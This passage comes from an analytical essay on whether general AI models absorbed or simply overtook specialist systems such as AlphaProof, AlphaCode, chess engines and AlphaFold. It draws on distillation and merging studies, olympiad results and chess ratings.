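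The researchers then joined four of these prompts end to end, one each for mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. This raised the base model's average score from 50.41 to 67.83. Multi-teacher distillation of the same experts reached 67.79, and two weight-merging methods reached 67.27 and 67.47. On six other benchmarks, the joined prompts averaged 56.6, against 53.5 for distillation. A company could add or remove an ability by adding or removing its prompt.

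The 90% figure is probably a little high, because Zhang and colleagues reported the best score among the prompts they tried for each test. In some tests, the specialist had also gained only two or three points over its base model, so a small difference in score could change the percentage a lot.

Even so, a specialist whose improvement fits into 256 vectors probably learned little that was new. The unchanged base model must already have had most of the ability, and RL taught it when and how to use it. In one mathematics specialist, the prompt worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results, though written instructions to do the same had almost no effect. The ease of merging such specialists is therefore little evidence of how well merging would work for one that had learned to do things the general model could not do at all.

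### Where merged models fall short

A merged model can score close to the specialists on their own benchmarks and still get worse elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on sets of mathematics problems and distilled them back into the original model. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on benchmarks close to the training data. On harder contests, such as AIME, they scored 2% to 16% below the original model.

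The teachers had also got worse on the harder contests, so the students might have copied the decline. To check, the researchers switched the teacher to Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was better than the student at both kinds of problem. The student still finished almost 4% below its starting level on the hard contests when the training problems were narrow.

A small artificial experiment shows the same effect more clearly. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then used RL to train a teacher on problems with 11 to 14. Distillation passed on 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on these longer problems to a student. The teacher had also improved on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on, but the student received only 76% to 86% of that improvement.

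Combining abilities was harder still. The researchers gave a student one teacher for programming and another for long documents, and its scores rose on separate tests of each. On questions about long programs, which require both abilities, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18% to 24% lower than their best teacher.

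These results support Hassabis's worry about regression but suggest that it is partly avoidable. When Wang and colleagues kept the stronger teacher and replaced a tenth of the narrow training data with more varied mathematics, the student scored above its starting level on all five benchmarks. Adding prompts for which the original model was the teacher also helped, much as the frozen copy did in the Kuaishou experiment. Distillation also caused less forgetting than the alternatives. On the hard contests, students with several teachers lost 11 points on average, while models trained by mixed RL lost 16.

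In Xie and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, distillation methods differed somewhat in how well they preserved other abilities. Students that learned from their teachers' text lost between 1.6 and 3.3 points on unrelated benchmarks, while students that wrote their own text ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 0.6. The researchers judged that all their methods preserved these abilities about equally well, but the difference may be a reason to use the second, more resource-intensive method even when it adds nothing in the specialists' own domains.

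Nearly all of these experiments used models much smaller than those that companies sell. Wang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a 235-billion-parameter model, and the problem still did not appear minor. Companies also train on far more varied data, which was the remedy that worked best.

### From close relatives to systems like AlphaProof

In the merging tests, nearly all the specialists began as copies of the model that later absorbed them. They had the same architecture and vocabulary, and most had similar weights. They generated text without a separate search system. The results are good evidence that developers can merge closely related models. AlphaProof is less similar to these general models, because much of its strength came from running a search alongside its network.

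Most of the methods above would not work directly on AlphaProof. Adding up weight changes requires two networks with the same architecture and a common starting point. Scoring a student's tokens requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, or some way to translate between their vocabularies. Even if the vocabularies could be matched, scoring with AlphaProof's network alone would transfer only what the network can do without search. To transfer what the search adds, the search would have to run at each step of the student's own proof attempts, as AlphaGo Zero's search ran at every move. If an attempt had 100 steps and each search took a minute, scoring one attempt would take 100 minutes, and training would need many thousands of attempts.

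Text and records can pass between unrelated systems more easily. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained student models only on text written by specialist models. Each specialist's balance between domain skill and general ability carried over to its student, with a rank correlation of 0.96 over 27 evaluations. The pattern also held when student and teacher came from different model families. A general model could learn from AlphaProof's finished proofs in this way, though a proof leaves out the failed attempts that led to it.

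Chen and colleagues' method, REGEN, can also use the specialists' failures. It trains a general model on a log of every attempt the specialists made during RL and the reward for each. In mathematics, programming and instruction following, it matched multi-teacher distillation with much less compute. The two models don't have to share an architecture or vocabulary, although they did in the experiments. For AlphaProof, the equivalent log would contain its proof attempts and whether Lean accepted each one.

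A direct test would start with one general model and train three versions of it with equal computation. The first would learn from AlphaProof's proofs and search logs. The second would get only AlphaProof's formal problems and the Lean checker, and learn by reinforcement learning. The third would train on other mathematics of similar quality. All three would attempt new problems with the same token limit and no outside search, and researchers would compare them with AlphaProof both with and without its search.

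If the first version did best, AlphaProof's outputs would be worth absorbing. If the second matched the first and beat the third, the valuable parts would be the problems and the checker, which do not depend on AlphaProof having solved anything. If all three did equally well, that would suggest a general model could overtake AlphaProof without its help.

The researchers should also sort the problems by how long AlphaProof had to search. A high average recovery could come entirely from problems that its network nearly solved without search. High recovery on the problems that needed the longest searches would show that the general model had gained what the search added. Wang and colleagues' results suggest also testing the general model on tasks that combine formal proof with another skill, such as finding the flawed step in a long paper and proving a corrected version.

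## Programming and mathematics: absorbed or overtaken

No developer appears to have published a comparison like that for AlphaProof. But the public record of general models overtaking specialist systems is fullest in programming and mathematics, and it is detailed enough to rule out some explanations.

Another possible explanation, besides absorption and independent overtaking, is a *common cause*, meaning that both systems improved because of something they shared, such as better pre-trained language models, the same RL methods, more computation or the same staff. The general model would then have become just as strong even if nobody had built the specialist, as in independent overtaking, but the two kinds of system would tend to improve at about the same time.

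### How o3 did without a contest scaffold

AlphaCode filtered and grouped up to a million sampled programs per problem. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, solved nearly twice as many problems and did better than 85% of competitors on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Engineers designed the method both systems used to choose their ten submissions.

OpenAI's o1 passed that level without any such method. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI placed it above 89% of Codeforces competitors. The four-point gap means little because the two systems faced different contests. But by then a model like o1 can't have had much left to learn from AlphaCode's programs.

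OpenAI then built a specialist of its own, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. The company continued o1's RL training on hard programming problems and taught it to write and run programs in the language C++. It also put the model in a scaffold much like AlphaCode's:

1. The scaffold split each problem into subtasks, which are versions of the problem with different limits on the input and separate marks. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
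2. The model wrote more programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check that an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The scaffold kept inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted, and used 256 of them per subtask.
3. Programs that gave identical outputs on all 256 inputs went into one cluster.
4. The scaffold scored each program with a learned scoring function and took off points for errors on the generated inputs or failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. The engineers tuned these penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.
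5. The scaffold submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. After solving a subtask, it discarded any program for a larger subtask that disagreed with the solution on the smaller one's inputs.

OpenAI measured the effects of some of these parts separately on Codeforces, whose ratings work much like Elo ratings. The extra training raised the model's rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2,092, and the full scaffold raised it to 2,214. Discarding the failed programs, the simplest part of the scaffold, therefore provided 285 of the 407 points that the scaffold added.

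At the olympiad, the method of choosing submissions made a large difference:

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Clustering and reranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | The samples with the most reasoning | 395.64 |

The score of 213 put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile of contestants. The programs it wrote included enough good ones to score 362, which would have earned a gold medal (about 360 points), but its scaffold did not select enough of them. Random selection would have scored 156, so the scaffold recovered only about 28% of the points that random selection missed, (213 − 156)/(362 − 156).

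OpenAI later ran a version of o3 on the same problems, giving it each whole problem in a single prompt, without division into subtasks, clusters or tuned penalties. o3 scored higher than o1-ioi had with 10,000 submissions per problem, so it must have solved subtasks that o1-ioi had not, and better selection can't fully explain its score.

During training, o3 learned to check its own work. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. In one example, the inputs were strings of up to four letters made only of "a" and "b". o1-ioi's scaffold also ran programs on inputs that the model had generated, and OpenAI described o3's checking as a partial version of that hand-designed strategy. Unlike the scaffold, o3 did the checking within one chain of reasoning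 and could correct the program before submitting it.

OpenAI's engineers still did some sampling and selection. They drew 1,024 programs per olympiad problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. On Codeforces they drew 1,162 programs per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose up to ten. For one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, yet the scoring function's first choice was correct. For eight of the problems o3 solved, ten random picks would have had at most a 20% chance of including a correct program. The olympiad result is therefore good evidence that o3 did not need the elaborate scaffold, but it is not good evidence that o3 could succeed with a single attempt.

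It is less clear how much o1-ioi contributed to o3. OpenAI wrote that o3's checking strategies emerged from RL, which would mean the model developed them itself. Human contestants also test fast programs against slow ones, so o3 could have learned this from ordinary text about programming. It could also have trained on the same problems as o1-ioi, or on o1-ioi's successful programs, which would count as absorption, but OpenAI did not list the training data. OpenAI also gave o3 more RL training and newer data, so comparing the two systems does not isolate the effect of any one change.

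The evidence supports different explanations for different steps. OpenAI reused AlphaCode's technique in o1-ioi's scaffold, a documented transfer from one specialized system to another. The general model o1 probably overtook AlphaCode. The step from o1-ioi to o3 could be absorption or the result of a common cause, since OpenAI built both with the same kind of training. To settle which it was, OpenAI would have to disclose whether o3's training included o1-ioi's problems or solutions, and how well o3 would have done without them.

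### General models as teachers of specialists

By 2026 the transfer also ran from general models to specialized ones. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) described how NVIDIA built a specialist for that year's informatics olympiad. NVIDIA trained its general model Nemotron 3 Ultra on solutions that another general model, GLM-5.2, had written to programming problems.

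With one attempt per problem on the 2025 olympiad, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points. Nemotron earned 45.5% before this training and 59.4% after it. The team then compressed the model's weights to make it run 3.7 times faster during the contest, which reduced its score to about 53%. Without its scaffold, the specialist NVIDIA entered was therefore weaker than the general model that had taught it.

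The scaffold made up for this. In each of five rounds, it generated at least 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that behaved differently from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. The system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. It ran during the olympiad under the same time and submission limits as the contestants, but it was an unofficial entry and used up to 760 graphics processors.

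Part of AlphaCode's method survived in the scaffold, where Ficek and colleagues sampled many programs and grouped them by behaviour, a practice they traced to AlphaCode. A year earlier, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had used a similar scaffold to bring the general model gpt-oss-120b to gold-medal level. They mentioned no special training in their summary of the method. By October 2026, a different scaffold had brought another general model, Kimi K3, to full marks on the 2026 problems, according to *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026).

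NVIDIA's experiments also compared two of the ways an ability can pass between models. On a smaller Nemotron model, training on a stronger model's worked solutions raised the olympiad score from 21.7% to 46.7%. RL with only problems and automatic tests raised it from 21.7% to 24.9% in 30 training steps. RL after training on the worked solutions added another 1.8 points. A longer RL run might have narrowed the difference, but copying a stronger teacher was the quicker method here.

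A company that already has the best general model has no stronger one to copy. A specialized system is useful for training that model only while the system is better at its specialty, and AlphaCode had lost that lead by the time of o1. AlphaProof is a better candidate because in the summer of 2024 it could prove theorems that general models could not.

### How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached 28 points

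AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's training loop to mathematics, with proof steps in place of moves and Lean in place of the rules of the game. Gemini first translated problems into Lean. For each one, a language model proposed steps, and a search combined them into attempts to prove or disprove the statement. Trying to disprove statements is useful because a faulty translation can turn a true statement into a false one. The developers then trained the language model further on the proofs that Lean accepted.

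AlphaProof worked through millions of statements in this way in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and it kept training during the contest. For a problem it could not solve, it generated variations, proved those it could and learned from the proofs until it found a full solution. Unlike a search with a fixed network, it therefore changed its own weights while working on a single problem.

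AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. Its language model suggested additions to a diagram, such as a new point on a line, and its symbolic engine deduced what followed. Google trained the language model on ten times as much synthetic data as it had used for the first version, and made the engine about 100 times faster. The new version could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first.

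AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems. AlphaProof solved two in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. At seven points per problem, they earned 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. Google DeepMind acknowledged that people had translated the problems into formal language by hand and that the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students have two sessions of 4.5 hours.

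Google also tried a natural-language system based on Gemini on the same problems and wrote that the results "showed great promise", but published no score. This work was therefore under way before anyone knew how well AlphaProof would do, so it did not begin as an attempt to copy AlphaProof's success.

### Two general models reach gold in 2025

A year later, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points. Willison noted that they solved the same five problems and missed the same one. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the human time limits. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its own.

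The scores understate the change since 2024, because AlphaProof had several days per question and questions that someone had rewritten in a more convenient form, while Deep Think had neither advantage. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in the blog post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, warned that either one makes the contest much easier. He added that contestants could also do better by working in parallel and submitting only their best answer, and he declined to comment on any result whose method a company had not disclosed beforehand.

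Google disclosed somewhat more about its method than OpenAI did. Luong and Lockhart reported that Google had trained Gemini on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions, and put general hints about olympiad problems into its instructions. They did not say where the theorem-proving data came from or whether any of it was in Lean. Deep Think explored several possible solutions at once and could combine them before answering. The olympiad's officials certified the answers, but not the model or the process that produced them.

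OpenAI's researchers described their method only in general terms. Alexander Wei attributed the result to advances in general-purpose RL and to longer thinking. Noam Brown said the company had collected and curated high-quality mathematical data, and that new techniques had made its models much better at tasks whose results are hard to check. The olympiad's organisers had invited OpenAI to a Lean version of the contest, but the company declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language.

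OpenAI's result is the strongest evidence that general models did not absorb their ability to write proofs from AlphaProof. Google published AlphaProof's full methodology in *Nature* only in November 2025, four months after the contest. OpenAI could have learned from Google's 2024 announcement that RL with AlphaZero's algorithm worked for proofs, but not how to reproduce the system. It also had no access to AlphaProof's millions of proof attempts, beyond what Google had published. AlphaProof's training relied on Lean to check proofs, and Lean cannot check a proof written in English, so OpenAI needed another way to reward good proofs.

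OpenAI reached 35 points without AlphaProof, so a general model did not need it to reach that level. AlphaProof may still have helped Gemini. A model can learn which strategies work from Lean proofs even if it later writes in English, and Google could have used AlphaProof's successes to get the same result with less computation.

General models had also been improving at this kind of problem for some time. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that models available in March 2025, such as o3-mini, already had much of what hard olympiad-style proofs require. On this view, Deep Think's training brought out an ability that was almost there. Still, models released before the contest did much worse than Deep Think. In *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, the best of them scored under 40%, and Grok 4 scored 11.9%. Something in the two companies' unreleased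 methods therefore made a large difference, but both companies improved at the same time, and only one of them owned AlphaProof.

### The olympiad in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which runs the app RedNote, announced that their models had earned perfect scores at that year's olympiad. Xiaohongshu said no language model had done this before under official judging, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

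Outside testers found that models already on sale could do the same. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the six problems, which the organisers had released after every model's training data ended. The testers ran the models in each company's web interface and coding agent, and in their own scaffold, AutoFyn. They gave seven points for a complete proof and none if any essential step was missing. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn. The weaker models gained 2 to 11 points from AutoFyn, but none solved Problem 3 in 18 attempts.

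*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (Khan) reports a test of eight models by the coding-tool company Cline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold, in a run that cost 12 cents. Two years earlier, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had missed gold after up to three days of computation.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the proofs |
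|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, one of them chair of the problem committee |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Olympiad coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's model | 42 | Olympiad officials |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Olympiad officials |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in a coding agent | 42 | Another AI model, with review by three past medallists |
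| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | AI models |

The last score is the least reliable. NVIDIA's team found that AI judges had given its own proofs about 32 points, while the official graders gave them 30. Two independent sets of AI judges had both credited flawed proofs of Problems 3 and 6. With an error of that size, DeepSeek V4 Flash would lose its medal.

NVIDIA's entry is useful mainly because the company explained how it was made. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists the data, the rewards and the search, unlike the short statements of 2025. The team began with about 16,000 hard problems from an online mathematics community. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model, wrote proofs, revised the ones that failed and judged the results. This produced 414,890 training examples, of which 57% taught the model to assess proofs and only 14% showed first attempts at writing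 one. The team used these examples to train one specialised copy of Nemotron 3 Ultra. It trained another by RL on problems that the original Nemotron had solved in one to three out of four attempts, as judged by a different DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale.

At the contest, the original Nemotron and the two specialised copies wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. The specialised copies then judged each proof 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were favourable. Otherwise it revised the best attempts for up to eight rounds. It used no outside tools, including proof checkers such as Lean.

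This absorption is well documented, but it drew on specialists other than AlphaProof, which does not appear in the training recipe. The rewards largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's specialist in natural-language proofs, and V3.2-Speciale had also trained with that specialist's data and reward method. AlphaProof used Lean to determine which proofs to reward, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 trained a model to judge them. A trained judge can assess any proof written in ordinary language, but it can also lead to the kind of shared error that the olympiad's graders found.

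General models can now also write formal proofs, AlphaProof's specialty. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports that general models in a scaffold solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university contest problems in formal language, and that Lean checked every proof. This weakens the case for keeping AlphaProof for its guarantees, because a general model can write Lean proofs without a specialist, though it still needs Lean to check them.

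### A conjecture that no specialist had settled

The general model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 provides a different kind of evidence, because it had no specialist's solution to absorb. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n such pairs, since each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

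Shrinking the grid gives more pairs at distance 1. On a grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes 1, about 8n pairs are at distance 1. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways to reach n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent, C/log log n, falls towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that the extra term must fall towards zero for every arrangement of points.

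OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a number above zero that stays fixed as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014. Erdős's grid can be described by the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with number systems that have more symmetries, and used existing theorems from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. According to OpenAI, specialists in that field knew these theorems well but were very surprised that the theorems had consequences for plane geometry.

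Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called OpenAI's Erdős result the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself" (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026). By August the company had used an early version of its next model, Astra, to solve ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent the same money on without solving. OpenAI also had not said how many attempts failed in the test that produced the Erdős result, which covered a collection of his problems.

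AlphaProof's olympiad proofs would have been little direct help to OpenAI's model. The main step in the proof was to connect two distant fields, which the model is more likely to have learned from the mathematical literature than from a specialist system's solutions to contest problems. The model is therefore unlikely to have succeeded by absorbing a specialist's outputs. Absorption of methods remains possible, because OpenAI published the proof and a shortened version of the model's reasoning but not how it had trained the model. Google had also moved beyond contests, adapting a general model for research mathematics in its Aletheia agent.

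### The case for a common cause

Many people worked on both Google's specialist and general projects. Thang Luong led the work on AlphaGeometry 2 and the natural-language system in 2024, and led the Gemini entry in 2025 with Edward Lockhart, who had worked on AlphaProof. Of the 35 other leads and key contributors Google named in 2025, 14 had contributed to its 2024 systems, including both leaders of AlphaGeometry 2's development. At OpenAI, Alexander Wei helped design o1-ioi's method for choosing submissions and then led the work on the 2025 olympiad model.

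Published staff lists can't show whether shared staff reflects absorption or a common cause. Lockhart may have learned something from AlphaProof that improved Gemini, in which case he carried a technique from a specialized system into a general model. Or he may have been just as useful to Gemini without AlphaProof, because he already understood RL.

The timing better supports the common-cause explanation. In 2024, Google trained a language model by RL on proofs that Lean could check, and OpenAI did much the same with programs that tests could check. Both companies started from pre-trained language models, which were improving, and used large amounts of computation on problems with a clear measure of success. The following year, both extended RL to natural-language proofs and reached the same score in the same week. Improvements in RL and language models explain this pattern more simply than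 separate transfers from AlphaProof to Gemini and from o1-ioi to OpenAI's mathematics.

Many companies had strong models by 2026, though few of them had built anything like AlphaProof. This does not settle the matter in favour of independent overtaking, because the companies did not all get there independently. NVIDIA learned from DeepSeek's models, and other companies may have trained on their competitors' outputs without saying so. If one general model had absorbed something from a specialist, models trained on its outputs could have acquired it without their developers knowing.

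On current evidence, AlphaProof was most likely an early demonstration of what RL and better language models could do in mathematics, and general models then surpassed it using much the same methods. AlphaProof may have contributed data or techniques to Gemini, but no public evidence shows how much. The case for absorption is stronger in programming, where o3 learned part of a strategy that OpenAI's engineers had earlier built by hand, although it may have learned it independently.

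Google could resolve most of the uncertainty about mathematics by saying whether Deep Think's theorem-proving data included AlphaProof's proofs or its library of translated problems. If it did, Google could test how much that material mattered by training a smaller Gemini model with and without it. OpenAI would need to explain how it rewarded natural-language proofs and whether a specialised model judged them. NVIDIA has shown that a company can publish this much detail and still compete, although restrictions on other people's problems prevented it from releasing all its programming data. The most useful disclosure from the Chinese companies with perfect scores would be a list of the models whose outputs they trained on.

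## Domains where specialists remain ahead

General models passed specialist systems in programming and mathematics within three years. They have not done so in chess, Go, protein structure prediction or weather forecasting, although specialist systems in all four have performed at a high level for years.

### How well general models play chess and Go

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had general models play 32 games each against eight chess engines of varying strength, without engine help. On the website Lichess's rating scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, both at high reasoning effort. The median grandmaster on Lichess has a rating of 2730 in fast games. The two models therefore play like strong amateurs, though newer models may do better.

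Specialist chess systems are far ahead even with their search switched off. The researchers rated the Leela Chess Zero network at 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). That is 786 points above Gemini's 2201, so Gemini would be expected to score about one point in 93 games against it. Stockfish, which uses search, has passed 3700, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*, but that rating comes from games between engines, so comparing it directly with Gemini's would be misleading. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google wrote that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

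A general model's chess rating depends heavily on the test. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists a leaderboard that put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026) with a summary written by Claude, reports a rating of only 1149 on another test, ChessBench. Some of the difference may come from illegal moves, which cost Gemini up to 8.5% of its games on ChessBench. A player who forfeits 8.5% of games can't score more than 91.5% against even the weakest opponent, which corresponds to a rating lead of only about 410 points. A test that relies on weak opponents will therefore underrate such a player.

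The same blog post reports that Claude Opus made a legal move 8% of the time on its own and 73% of the time when it had a list of the legal moves. A low rating can therefore reflect trouble keeping track of the board as well as poor choice of moves.

General models have improved quickly at chess from a low starting point. In late 2025, *LLM CHESS* estimated the rating of OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, at about 758. Kaggle, Google's website for machine-learning contests, runs Game Arena, a competition in which models play from text alone, with "no tools, no move validation", according to organisers quoted by Chessdom. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the competition's chess rankings, well above the Gemini 2.5 models.

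Unfamiliar chess positions were still difficult for general AI models in December 2025, when every leading model solved less than 40% of the 100 new puzzles in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025). Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two solved 75%. The puzzles given to the humans were slightly harder than average, so the comparison may understate their lead over the models.

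Nobody appears to have published a comparable rating of a general language model against a strong Go engine such as the open-source KataGo. The gap is probably at least as wide as in chess, because a full-sized board has 361 points to keep track of, and a ladder (a capturing sequence that can run across the board) can depend on a stone on the far side.

### Hard to learn, or not worth teaching

Language models trained on chess can play it much better than general ones do. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that one of Meta's Llama language models, trained on chess, reached an estimated rating of 2630. It won or drew more than half of its games against Stockfish at strength level 7, which the researchers rated at about 2500. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report a more modest result, an 8-billion-parameter model that approached the level of much larger reasoning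 models after training. Google's MAV and the searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues, both transformers, had already played at about grandmaster level.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its chess strength. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* cites a 2023 rating estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *LLM CHESS* rated o3, a far more capable model overall, about 1,000 points lower. The two tests differed too much for the exact gap to be meaningful, but o3 should have been well ahead if chess strength simply followed general ability.

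Up to about grandmaster level, the gap between general models and chess engines mostly reflects what companies have chosen to train. Google wrote that its language models are not built to specialise in any game, and Epoch AI calls the broader significance of chess "low". Above that level, companies would also have to replace Stockfish's search, which no network has fully learned. The successful chess models were also specialists, so these experiments don't show that a general assistant could learn chess this well and keep its other abilities.

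Bhaskar and colleagues got around the problem by building the specialist into the language model. Their system, Queen, connects Leela's network of 240 million parameters to a small general language model with 3 billion. They added a layer before every second layer of the language model to read Leela's internal representation of the board. They trained these connections on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces could give check, while keeping both original networks fixed.

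The team then used 15,000 positions explained by GPT-5.6 Sol to teach Queen the format of a good explanation, and improved it with a version of AlphaGo Zero's loop that works in words:

1. Queen suggests three promising moves in a position and explains the position that follows each of them.
2. Another language model combines the three explanations into one for the original position, saying why the best move is better than the others.
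3. Stockfish compares the combined explanation's line of play with Queen's original one, and the team discards the new explanation if its move is worse or illegal.
4. Queen trains on the explanations that remain, and the loop starts again.

Seven rounds raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697, well above any general model in the test.

It is hard to separate Queen's ability from Leela's, but Queen probably owes most of its strength to the Leela network inside it, which plays 290 points better. Novaknown's headline cites the language model's rating of 514 without that network, which is the rating the researchers gave any model that lost all 32 games. They ran that test before the seven rounds of improvement. A version that kept the network but skipped the questions about the board also got 514, so both parts were necessary at that stage. Queen does not just copy Leela, though. In 1,000 positions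 with at least five good moves, it chose a different move from Leela's 54% of the time.

Queen therefore falls between absorption and tool use, much like the biology module that Shanghai AI Laboratory attached to Intern-S2-Preview. The general model can't work without the specialist, but the specialist's knowledge remains in separate weights.

General models can also write a chess program instead of learning chess. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested chess engines that coding agents had written in many programming languages. The best engine, written in Java, reached a rating of about 2096, and the median engine was between 1400 and 1700. The best engine is far weaker than Stockfish but roughly as strong as general models playing chess themselves, though the two ratings use different scales.

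### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the string and returns an estimated position for every atom and a confidence score for each part. For a protein of 300 amino acids, that means 7,200 coordinates for roughly 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen.

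AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had already determined. It also uses related proteins from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are probably touching in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit with the other. AlphaFold produces a prediction in minutes or hours, which gives researchers a starting point for experiments that might otherwise take months or years, as Scientific American explains. The 2020 version dominated CASP, a blind test that compares predictions with unpublished experimental results. The 2024 version also handles proteins bound to DNA, RNA and possible drugs.

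A model trained on text doesn't learn to predict protein structures as a by-product. Scientific papers discuss what a structure looks like and what it does, but rarely print the position of every atom. Coordinates are also awkward to learn as text. Turning a molecule on its side changes all its coordinates but not its structure, yet next-token training would penalize the turned version. It would also penalize 9.9 and 3.1 equally as substitutes for 10.0, because both are different tokens from the correct one. AlphaFold 2's training loss measured errors as distances and didn't change when the whole molecule was rotated.

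A general model could still absorb AlphaFold's ability. That ability is mostly in AlphaFold's network rather than in a long search, so in that respect it should be easier to distil than AlphaProof's. More than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions are also available as training data in a public database from Google. Google could give Gemini a separate output for coordinates, as developers have done for images, and train it on these structures. But this would duplicate what AlphaFold already does, which is why Hassabis saw no need for it. No company appears to have shown a general model that matches AlphaFold without calling it.

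### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Many of its members now work on Gemini, which could look like absorption.

The change had been gradual, and a spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that some people joined projects based on Gemini. Others went to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, or moved to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, created in 2021. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors of the original AlphaFold papers had left the company. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2 with Hassabis, had first moved to an internal group working on improving Google's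 coding models. He then announced that he was going to Anthropic, where two AlphaFold colleagues were to join him.

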